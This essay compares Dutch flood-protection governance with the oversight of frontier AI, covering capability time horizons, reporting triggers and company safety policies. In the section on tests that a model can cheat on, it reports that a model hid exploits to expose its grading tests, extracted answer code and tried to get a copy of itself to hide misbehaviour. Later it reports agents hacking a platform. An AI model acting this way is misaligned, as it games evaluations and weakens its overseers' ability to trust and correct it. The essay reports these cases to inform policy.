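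The OECD found a "striking 'awareness gap'" among Dutch citizens. Many did not know the basics of evacuation policy or whether their own home stood on a flood plain. The OECD attributed this largely to trust in government and the absence of a major flood disaster since 1953. If this is right, the memory of that flood survives mainly among politicians, officials and people in the southwest. It may still influence policy, because politicians and officials write the budgets, but probably not through pressure from voters.

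Coalition government is a more convincing explanation. No Dutch party governs alone, and each of the six new cabinets contained at least one party from the cabinet before it. Each therefore included a party that had already agreed to the programme, whereas a general election in Britain can replace every minister at once.

The same system can also crowd out water projects, because coalition parties bargain hardest for things their voters notice. Grinwis found no money in the new coalition agreement's budget annex for the pumping station at IJmuiden or the sluices in the Afsluitdijk. The agreement did name Zuidasdok, a road and rail project in Amsterdam. Money for IJmuiden came only in October.

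Finally, the programme may have lasted because the parties already agreed on it. The House adopted the Delta Act unanimously in 2011, with the PVV's votes, and on this view the act recorded an agreement that would have held without it. Testing this would require a case in which the agreement collapsed but the law held, and there isn't one. The parties agree that the country needs strong dikes, and the law sets standards for them. They disagree about how much to spend and where to build, but the law has no binding rule on those questions. The pattern would therefore look much the same whether the law or the agreement protected the programme.

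The October 2026 decisions show how quickly the agreement breaks down over money. Joop's *Vincent Karremans (VVD) dreigt Nederlandse natuur (en economie) in de afgrond*, an opinion piece hostile to the minister, blames the VVD for neglecting maintenance for decades and then taking money from water quality to repair the damage. It quotes Habtamu de Hoop, a left-wing member of the House, accusing the minister of "duct-tape politics".

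The water boards, coalition government and the memory of 1953 do not easily explain the programme's continuity, because all three were already there in the decades before 2010, when the dikes fell behind. Bloemen and colleagues cite a rough analysis that attributes about 40% of the need to invest in flood protection to climate change and sinking land, and the other 60% to a maintenance backlog combined with outdated standards.

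These older factors explain why no cabinet would abandon flood protection better than they explain why the Dutch started to catch up around 2010. The possible causes that were new by then are the commissioner, the yearly deadline, the separate fund, and the political agreement that produced all three. The evidence does not clearly separate their effects, but the yearly deadline is the strongest candidate, because without it ministers could have agreed in principle every year without deciding anything.

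### The Thames plan, without a commissioner or a fund

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which gave the Dutch the idea for their pathway maps, provides a rough comparison. England's Environment Agency drew it up, and Bloemen and colleagues compared it with the Delta Programme:

| | Thames Estuary 2100 | Delta Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Area | One estuary, including London | The whole country |
| Coordination | An executive agency | A government commissioner |
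| Money | First ten-year programme of £350 million | Separate fund, planned fourteen years ahead |
| Indicators | Ten | Eight |
| Regular check | Every five years | Every year |
| Full review | Every ten years | Every six years |

The British plan did well without the Dutch institutions. The government approved it, along with its budget for the first ten years. Planners earmarked land for future defences even though developers wanted to build there. Bloemen and colleagues found that the flexible approach helped win support in both countries.

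This is decent evidence that a pathway plan can start without a commissioner, but weaker evidence that it can last without one. The comparison dates from 2017, five years after the plan, and the Conservatives had led every British government in between. The plan had also not yet needed much money. Its budget was £35 million a year, and its most expensive step, the new barrier, is still decades away. The Dutch have not taken their most expensive step either, so the hardest test is still ahead in both countries.

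Another reason for caution is that several of the researchers, including Bloemen, had worked on one of the two programmes, though they discussed their findings with outsiders at conferences. Flood defences are also easy to justify financially in London. The Environment Agency wanted its flood programme as a whole to bring benefits approaching eight times its costs, because money was scarce. A capital full of expensive property can pass such a test, but a village on an eroding coast usually can't. In the Netherlands, the benefits of large public investments should preferably at least equal their costs.

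By 2017 no other adaptive plan in the United Kingdom had reached the scale of the Thames plan. The Dutch had six regional strategies under one programme, some for thinly populated areas. The difference may be due to money, geography or the water boards, but it suggests that a central coordinator is more useful for spreading the method across a country than for keeping a single good plan going.

### Building in low-lying polders

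The programme was least insulated from politics where flood policy meets housing. The OECD expected about 500,000 new houses in the Randstad, the urban west of the country, by 2040. It pointed out that the municipalities and developers who profit from building do not necessarily pay the extra cost of water management.

Verdaas took this up in 2024, complaining that investors and authorities were still launching plans the country could regret, and that water-intensive projects were going ahead in places already short of water (Duurzaam Ondernemen published the text). By September 2026 the second review, as summarised by IamExpat, was urging the government to reconsider controversial housing in low-lying polders.

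The Delta Commissioner has little power to get his way, because he can only advise and the Delta Act does not cover land use. The decisions belong to municipalities, provinces and a housing minister who has to answer for the current housing shortage.

The flood standards don't help the Delta Commissioner much either. According to Bloemen and colleagues, the experts who set them assumed 20 million inhabitants by 2050 and economic growth of 2.5% a year, which more than doubles the economy over 35 years. A developer can therefore fairly argue that the dikes will be strong enough for the new houses. Because the standards account for growth wherever it occurs, they give nobody a reason to build on higher ground.

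The risk of a dike breach is also a weaker argument against building in polders than it seems, and the housing minister has a good case on this point. Suppose a flood would do €100,000 of damage to each new house and the dike has a yearly flood probability of 1 in 3,000. The expected damage is about €33 per house per year. That figure leaves out deaths and regional disruption, but even several times as much would be small next to the cost of not having a home.

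Heavy rain collects in the lowest places, where sea dikes can't help, and someone has to pump the water out for as long as people live there. A housing estate also occupies its land for a century or more, and a later step in an adaptation pathway may need that land. Keeping the land free means telling its owner not to build, which politicians find harder than paying for a dike.

When housing has conflicted with freshwater concerns, the House has leaned towards housing. A few minutes after pleading for more money for the Delta Fund, Grinwis asked Tieman about a housing motion he had submitted with Peter de Groot. The motion had already got a waterfront project near Lelystad moving again, and Grinwis wanted the same for one at Monnickendam. He said that Madlener had promised to work on it although his officials were not keen, and that the House insisted in any case. He called the freshwater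 objections so marginal that one could hardly take them seriously.

Grinwis may well be right about a single project. The IJsselmeer and Markermeer cover about 1,800 square kilometres, so filling in 100 hectares would remove less than 0.06% of the storage. But the same argument could be made for each later project, and the losses would add up. Houses at the waterline also make it harder to let the lake level vary more, as the second review proposed. Grinwis did take fresh water seriously elsewhere, and said the ministry was paying too little attention to it in the southwest.

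Members of the Tweede Kamer know that these goals can conflict with housing plans. In the second of their published written questions about the 2026 programme, they asked how many planned homes were limited by flood safety or water supply. Including that number in every annual report would be an easy improvement.

The OECD proposed stronger remedies. It suggested making the outcome of the Water Assessment, a Dutch procedure that examines how a building plan will affect the water system, binding. It also wanted those who build in flood-prone areas to bear the costs. A charge seems the better starting point, because it would let a municipality build in a polder if the homes are worth it, and would make the builder compare the price of building there with the price elsewhere. Neither remedy would be popular during a housing shortage.

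### Whether insulation takes choices from voters

The better a government protects flood policy from elections, the less say voters have over it. The OECD wanted decisions on costly works "shielded from short-term political considerations". Verdaas, the unelected Delta Commissioner, has told the country to double its spending on water. Voters who would prefer schools or lower taxes to protection for the year 2090 can reasonably question his right to call for this.

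Parliament still decides whether the programme continues. The House votes every year on the Delta Fund's budget, and the programme cannot go far without that money. The cabinet cannot shift large sums between years on its own. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2026) explained, when it moved money from 2027 to 2026, that the budget is a law and changing it takes another law. An ordinary majority could also repeal the Delta Act.

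Politicians have also kept the largest decisions for themselves. Bloemen and colleagues cite research by the government's economic planning bureau on a century of flood protection, which found that the decisions to shorten the southwestern coastline in 1954 and to give the rivers more room in 2005 were both political. Economists came in afterwards to find the cheapest way to carry them out.

The events of 2025 and 2026 support this reply. The House got the Lelystad project moving, and the cabinet cut drought spending shortly after the commissioner had asked for more. He could not prevent either decision. People who object to the programme on democratic grounds overestimate how much it has taken out of politics.

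A more serious complaint is that elected politicians have the power to decide but give the programme little attention. Eight members attended the start of the budget debate in February 2026. Besides the fund's budget, they had sixteen letters from the minister to discuss, including the cabinet's reply to the Delta Programme and letters on bathing water, chemical pollution and fertiliser.

Bloemen and colleagues also recommend a "free thinking space" in which planners can consider measures that are not yet politically acceptable. This is sensible early in planning, but it becomes a problem if the public hears about the options only after experts have dropped most of them. The awareness gap makes that more likely. The OECD called for a more open debate about who pays for water as well as for shielding.

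The objection is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Few voters would gain from being able to postpone maintenance of a storm surge barrier, and the people who would suffer from the delay may be too young to vote. But Verdaas warned that the country will not be able to prevent all the damage from climate change even if it doubles its spending, DutchNews reported, so somebody has to decide which farmland may turn salty and which neighbourhoods will have to live with flooded streets. Engineers can estimate the losses, but only elected politicians can legitimately choose who bears them, and they should have to defend that choice at an election.

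## How frontier AI differs from flood risk

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, leaves governments less time to act than flood risk does. Dutch governments had decades to pay for dikes or stop people building in polders, and they found stopping people harder. Many proposed responses to frontier AI are also of the harder kind, since they amount to telling a company to stop. Researchers worry that these models could help attackers break into computer networks, or could act in ways their developers cannot control. As with floods, governments would want to respond before the damage happens, so the Dutch arrangements look worth copying.

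How much of the Dutch design governments can copy for frontier AI depends on the differences below. They can handle differences of degree by adjusting the design, for instance by asking for reports more often, but differences of kind require something the design does not contain.

| | Dutch flood risk | Frontier AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decades between a warning and the limit | Months or a few years | Degree |
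| Source of the hazard | Sea, rivers and rain | Competing companies that earn money from it | Kind |
| Data | Public institutes and dike owners | Mostly the companies | Degree |
| Measurement | A gauge has no effect on the sea | A model can cheat on its test | Kind |
| Measure of harm | A resident's yearly chance of dying | None agreed | Degree for cyberattacks, kind for loss of control |
| Response | Mainly building | Mainly restraining companies | Degree |

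### How early the trigger has to come

The usual measure of speed is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures it for software tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures it for hacking tasks.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates from METR's results that the length of software tasks the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, is included, the doubling time is 4 months.

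Two delays then determine where a trigger belongs. A model may cross it the day after a report comes out, so the government can learn of this a full reporting interval (*R*) later. It then needs the lead time (*L*) before its response works. If capability doubles every *T* months, it grows over that period by a factor of 2 to the power (*L* + *R*) / *T*, and the trigger has to be that far below the limit:

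trigger = limit / 2^((*L* + *R*) / *T*)

With a doubling time of 4 months, a lead time of 12 months and yearly reports, the exponent is (12 + 12) / 4 = 6, so the trigger is 1/64 of the limit. With the same doubling time, a lead time of 6 months and quarterly reports, the exponent is (6 + 3) / 4 = 2.25, so the trigger is about 1/5 of the limit.

By the same reasoning, the Dutch lose little by reporting rarely on sea level. In the earlier example of a steady rise of 5 millimetres a year, a 50-centimetre limit and a 25-year lead time, yearly reports lower the latest decision point only from 37.5 to 37 centimetres, and reports every six years would lower it to 34.5 centimetres. But for AI, yearly reporting accounts for half of the 24 months in the first example. Quarterly reports would raise the trigger in that example from 1/64 to about 1/13, even with the lead time still at 12 months. A month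 saved on reporting raises the trigger exactly as much as a month saved on the response, and it is probably easier to save.

An update to the first yearly edition of the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, came out within the year. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains that a single annual report was too slow. It cites a study in which the length of tasks the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, which implies a doubling time of at most about 4.4 months.

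The trigger is very sensitive to the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Lead time 12 months, yearly reports | Lead time 6 months, quarterly reports |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1/8 | about 1/2 |
| 4.7 months | 1/34 | about 1/4 |
| 4 months | 1/64 | about 1/5 |
| 2 months | 1/4,096 | about 1/23 |

AISI's estimated doubling time for its hacking tasks was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. A yearly trigger set correctly in November would have been about four times too high by February. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

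The 2-month row is hypothetical, but there are signs of further acceleration. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic in 2026. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If AI keeps speeding up AI development, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI), the doubling time will shrink.

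The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to Noahpinion's summary of their work in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, each unit of progress has become more expensive, and good research ideas are probably getting harder to find. The disagreement matters for a trigger because an acceleration that depends on rising spending stops when the money runs out, while one that AI produces could sustain itself. Flood planners face a similar problem, because the collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs could also sustain itself, but over decades.

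### Whether real work shows the same speed

A doubling time describes the length of tasks in a test and does not measure harm. AISI cautioned that its results do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well a model would do against defended real-world systems. The longest task in its hacking suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, which makes results comparable but understates what the models can do.

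Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues that tests like these greatly overstate AI's progress on real research. His September 2026 guest post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses data OpenAI had published about research tasks inside the company. Without human help, OpenAI's models finished 86% of the tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimated that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, compared with three hours for Mythos Preview on METR's software tasks. The models' results in July were similar to their average for January to July.

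That is a problem for the four-month figure. If the horizon had doubled every four months, it would have been about 1.7 times as long in July as in April, the middle of the period. If Naam is right, a government has much more time, and a trigger set at 1/64 of the limit would go off years too early.

In November, however, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the models' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The October rate on the longer tasks was higher than the March rate on tasks half as long, so the horizon at a success rate of about a quarter had at least doubled in seven months. A doubling time of seven months would put the yearly trigger at about 1/11 of the limit.

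Naam also considered the new data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimated the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and an adjusted 16 minutes inside OpenAI, and argued that the gap between forecasts and real work was widening. Both readings can be correct, because the models may have improved a great deal on long tasks while still failing about one short task in five.

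How often an AI must succeed to pose a risk depends on the harm. A company that wants AI to do research without supervision needs reliability, because an AI that succeeds at each task 80% of the time will complete ten in a row only 11% of the time. An attacker can try again after a failure. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a network called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. If attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures, an attacker who made five would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar, which is fair for most jobs but less reassuring for hacking. However, the networks in AISI's simulations were small and undefended, so a real attacker's odds would be worse.

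METR's newest measurements also show uneven progress. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, the exponential trend continued for some capabilities, but the models were weaker on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

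A trigger based on checkable tasks would suit a hazard such as hacking, where a computer can immediately verify whether an attack worked. For self-improving AI, it could go off too early, because choosing a good research direction takes judgment and the results come slowly.

### A test the model can cheat on

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on what the evaluators do with such attempts:

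| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals about 18 months of progress, which is longer than either lead time in the trigger examples.

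Suppose, for illustration, that a government wants its response to work before any model can complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a working month. With yearly reports and a 12-month lead time, it would have to start responding when models reach 2.5-hour tasks. GPT-5 could already do three-hour tasks in August 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). With quarterly reports and a 6-month lead time, the trigger rises to about 34 hours. Depending on the scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached a third of that trigger, double it, or more than the 160-hour limit.

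The official reading would probably be 11.3 hours, because METR's standard method gives that figure. But a company that disliked the trigger, or a minister who wanted to act, could defend another number without saying anything false.

Honest attempts also produce wide margins of error. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee pointed out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. For its January update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

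Even the scale of AI time horizons is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in horizons may have been fast because it covered that easy range, but the formula for the trigger assumes that every doubling takes equally long.

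Tide gauges are noisy as well, but a gauge can measure the same sea for a century, and the noise averages out. AI evaluators have to keep replacing their tests because models become too capable for them, and each replacement interrupts the series of measurements.

Unlike the sea, an AI model might also behave differently when it is being measured. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught it. But it warned that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This is a difference in kind, because Dutch engineers don't have to consider whether a low water level is a deception.

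### Who holds the data

Dutch water data come from public institutes and the owners of the flood defences, while the best evidence about frontier AI is inside the companies that make it. METR could publish its overall conclusions about Anthropic freely, but it disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

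METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol included a similar note. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions. It still advised readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

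The companies also have models that nobody outside can test. Anthropic showed METR three that were better than anything the public had seen. The blogger thezvi observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can plausibly argue that the pace of progress has hardly changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. The acceleration shows up when the internal models are included.

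For an outside monitor, this gap has the same effect as a longer reporting interval. If public models trail internal ones by three months (an invented figure), the exponent in the second example rises from 2.25 to 3, and the trigger has to drop from about 1/5 of the limit to 1/8. Evaluators also add delays. METR warns on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that because of limited capacity it may measure some models long after release and skip others.

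The Dutch arrangement is less independent than this contrast suggests. The owners of dikes and barriers assess their own works, and the Delta Commissioner's right to information is narrow. But Dutch law requires these assessments and a report of the results to Parliament. A government could impose a similar duty on AI companies. OpenAI has itself called for mandatory public reporting on signs of self-improving AI.

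Competition makes such a duty harder to design. A water board has no rival that would profit from knowing where its dike is weak. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions protect its business, but they also have a partial safety justification, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research could make the hazard grow faster. The obvious compromise is to show a regulator more than the public sees, but the public would then have to take more on trust.

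### No equivalent of a death rate

The death rate in the formula for dike standards is uncertain, but engineers agree on what they are estimating and can check it against past floods. A longer time horizon for an AI model is at best comparable to a higher water level. To convert it into expected harm, an analyst would also have to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how often defenders would stop them and how much damage the remaining misuse would do. There is no accepted method for this conversion.

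The gap could narrow for cyberattacks, because attacks happen often, companies and insurers count the losses, and AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations. A regulator could eventually compare the predicted damage with the actual damage, much as Dutch engineers use flood simulations.

Deaths from a loss of control over an AI system are harder to estimate, because no catastrophe of that type has occurred and experts disagree about how one would unfold. Estimating a death rate per event requires at least some description of the event.

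But the Dutch have built freshwater supply channels without agreeing on a measurable goal. Governments should expect AI rules without a measure of harm to be as vulnerable to cuts as drought policy was.

### Building a dike or restraining a company

When a dike is too weak, the owner strengthens it and contractors get work. People who object mostly do so because of the cost or because they would lose their garden. The corresponding step in AI could be to delay a release, limit who may use a model or stop training it. The company would lose revenue and perhaps market position, and it could argue that the measurement was wrong. That argument would often be reasonable, since estimates of the same model's time horizon can be 11, 71 or over 270 hours.

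The lead time is also spent differently. Most of the 30 years for a storm surge barrier goes into planning and construction. A company can technically switch off a training run quickly, so most of the lead time for restraint would go into establishing the facts, getting legal authority and surviving a challenge in court. A government can do much of that work in advance, whereas building a barrier in advance means paying for the barrier.

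Restraint is also easier to undo than a barrier built on a false alarm, because a company that paused by mistake can resume. This supports acting on weaker signals than the Dutch would accept for a large barrier, even though one company and its customers bear the losses from a mistaken pause.

Flood risk, like AI risk, has a partly commercial source, because burning fossil fuels drives much of the sea-level rise and companies profit from selling them. The Delta Programme cannot restrain those companies, which it leaves to climate policy. It takes the rising sea as given and prepares the country for it. The closest counterpart in AI is defence. AISI, for example, urged organisations to strengthen their basic computer security now, because attackers may gain access to AI abilities that companies still control. Like building a dike, this work requires no permission from the company that creates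 the hazard. However, a programme limited to defence would leave the speed of AI development to the market.

Commercial interests also affect the Dutch system, as the disputes over building in low-lying polders show. The programme has experience of restricting businesses, but this is the part of its work with the poorest record. Restricting companies would be the main task of an AI programme, and those companies have more money at stake. Newsroom America noted that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, so a long pause would now cost outside investors as well.

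Restraint in AI development has to cover competitors as well as the leading company. By contrast, keeping one polder free of buildings reduces flood damage there even if the neighbouring municipality keeps building. If a government holds back only the leading AI company, a rival four months behind will still reach the same capability, so the restraint delays it by only four months. The Dutch face a milder version of this problem on the Rhine, where the strength of German dikes affects them but is outside their government's control.

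## Which features could carry over to frontier AI

Dutch AI policy has borrowed the Delta Programme's name but not its institutions. In 2025 a group outside government published an "AI Deltaplan", which the cabinet later cited in a paper to the Tweede Kamer. The AI Deltaplan appears to be mainly an investment plan. Blom, who co-wrote it, asked the Tweede Kamer in *Input voor Rondetafelgesprek "Optimaal Benutten van AI-kansen"* for a national research institute, an effort to attract foreign AI laboratories, and more use of AI by government programmers. He did not ask for a commissioner or anyone to monitor risks.

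According to the trade publication Computable, the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the Dutch cabinet, recommended a standing meeting of ministers on AI and a coordination centre to supply the government with knowledge. The motion *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* (2023) repeated that advice and described a centre where policymakers, supervisors and executive agencies would meet regularly. These meetings would resemble the consultations the Delta Commissioner organises, but the proposal does not include a commissioner, a yearly report or a fund.

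The Netherlands has also had a government commissioner for a digital field, information management. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2024) lists an evaluation of that post among the papers for a debate. Stix's *Foundations for the future* (2021) sketches a general blueprint for AI institutions. But no published proposal seems to model an AI body on the Delta Commissioner, so experts have not yet criticised the comparison below.

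| Dutch feature | Nearest AI arrangement in late 2026 | Does it carry over? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term office | A safety officer inside the company | Yes | Shorter term, protection against dismissal |
| Right to information | EU powers to demand documents and test models | Only in a stronger form | Access to unreleased models |
| Advice with a required reply | Outside reviews of a company's risk reports | Yes | Deadline in days, and a default if nobody replies |
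| Reserved funding | None for safety | Partly | A formula for the amount |
| Legal limit and signalling value | Companies' own thresholds | Partly | Someone other than the company sets and measures them |
| Tipping points from objectives | Descriptions of threats in company policies | For hacking, not yet for loss of control | Defences count as well as models |
| Signal Group | EU scientific panel | Yes | Access to internal results, advice throughout the year |
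| Six-yearly review | Companies' revisions of their own policies | Yes | Yearly, with no relaxing in between |

### An office with access to the companies

Anthropic has an official whose job is a little like the Delta Commissioner's. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, proposes changes to it, and decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. The officer is an employee, and the policy gives the post no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. This is normal in a company, but it means the officer has to warn about models while working for the people who want to sell them.

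A government office avoids that problem, and the fixed term is easy to copy. Seven years, the Dutch maximum, would be too long. If capability doubles every four months, it will double 21 times in that period, and a commissioner chosen for knowing today's systems would end up supervising very different ones. A five-year term would still be longer than a four-year parliament. The law should also list the grounds for dismissal, which the Delta Act does not, because an AI commissioner's advice could cost a company a lot of money within weeks, and the company would complain to the minister.

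The Dutch right to information would be nearly useless for AI in its present form, because the Delta Commissioner can obtain only data that others must already supply to ministers by law. AI companies would first need to have reporting duties, and some now exist. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund mention the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk that California requires under its law SB 53, and the safety reports that companies write under the EU's code of practice. A new commissioner could start by receiving copies of both.

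The EU's powers go much further than that. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models...", August 2026). It can demand documents, test a model, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No Dutch water official has comparable powers. However, the act applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory. METR's work at Anthropic showed that the strongest models are inside laboratories.

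In the United States, access depends more on goodwill or comes later. Illinois will require audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the first models auditors see will handle tasks about eight times as long as late-2026 models can. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) describes an executive order from early June under which companies may voluntarily give the federal government confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

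### Replies and money

The duty to reply is probably the easiest Dutch feature to copy. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and in some cases an outside reviewer must examine it and comment publicly, within 30 days if possible. The review is compulsory only if the report both covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information a reasonable outsider would need. The company's oversight trust can also request a review. Anthropic's policy does not require it to answer the reviewer.

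An AI version needs a deadline in days, since a yearly reply would arrive three doublings late, and a minimum standard for what counts as an answer. The cabinet's 2025 reply to the Delta Commissioner met the legal requirement by promising a study with no end date. Something similar has happened with AI in the Netherlands. In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, Dassen describes a 2023 motion that asked every ministry to analyse the effects of AI. The prime minister called the idea too bureaucratic, the House adopted it anyway, and a state secretary responded with a letter that, in Dassen's account, kept to generalities. Dassen's party had called for the analysis, so he isn't neutral, but his complaint is plausible. A better rule would require the minister to accept or reject each recommendation separately, with a reason and a date.

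Reserved funding carries over less well. The Delta Fund mainly pays for construction and maintenance, whereas restraining a company costs the government little beyond staff and lawyers. A fund would be more useful for testing models and for defence, such as securing hospital networks. Dassen proposes an earmarked tax on companies that replace employees with AI, but the money would pay for retraining rather than safety.

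A new fund should also avoid the Delta Fund's main weakness. The law protects what the Delta Fund's money is for, but not how much money it gets. A levy on the computing power that companies use for training would grow with the industry, so the new fund would need no yearly price adjustment. But the office would then have a financial interest in the growth of the companies it supervises. Companies could also set aside money themselves. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

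### Limits that companies set for themselves

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The early versions worked much like a legal limit. They defined capability levels and the safeguards for each, and Anthropic committed to pause if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* called this a "binary trigger".

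The policy originally had something like a signalling value as well. Anthropic designed its tests with a sixfold buffer, meant to give warning while a model was still short of the threshold. The time this bought depends on the rate of progress. Anthropic gives an illustration in which a company uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so that *effective compute*, the combination of the two, grows ninefold. If the buffer is measured in effective compute, it lasts:

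log 6 / log 9 ≈ 0.82 years, or about ten months

If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the buffer would last about five months. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to justify a precise number. That reason was honest, but the Dutch government set a number for its dike standards even though they also rest on uncertain estimates.

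On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause as well. Anthropic (2026) called the new version, like its predecessors, a voluntary framework. The newsletter Transformer ran its report under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The current text commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
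- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It must then match their safeguards before it goes ahead.

In other situations the company would "strongly consider" pausing. It defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace. This is a serious argument, and it also explains why a purely national limit on AI is weak. Williams and Freund were somewhat negative at first but came to prefer the new version, because an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They point out that the old pledge already had an escape clause if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards.

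They also report Anthropic's view that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The Dutch have a mild form of the same problem, because the ministry that relaxed the standards for the Wadden Islands also had to fund their dikes. In both cases, the remedy is to have the measuring done by someone who doesn't have to pay for the measures it triggers.

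Transformer's headline was premature in one respect, because both leading American companies paused some work within six months. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in one kind of training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had paused some of its training environments to install real-time monitoring and better isolate its test systems. Both companies acted after something had gone wrong, which is how Dutch flood policy mostly worked before the Delta Programme.

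In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level its own framework calls Critical for hacking ability. It then limited the cyber functions in the public release, so the threshold did have an effect. But OpenAI had defined the level, tested the model and chosen the remedy itself. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so two models with the same hacking ability can face different rules depending on who made them. A shared standard would prevent this, as it does in Dutch flood protection, where water boards do not each write their own.

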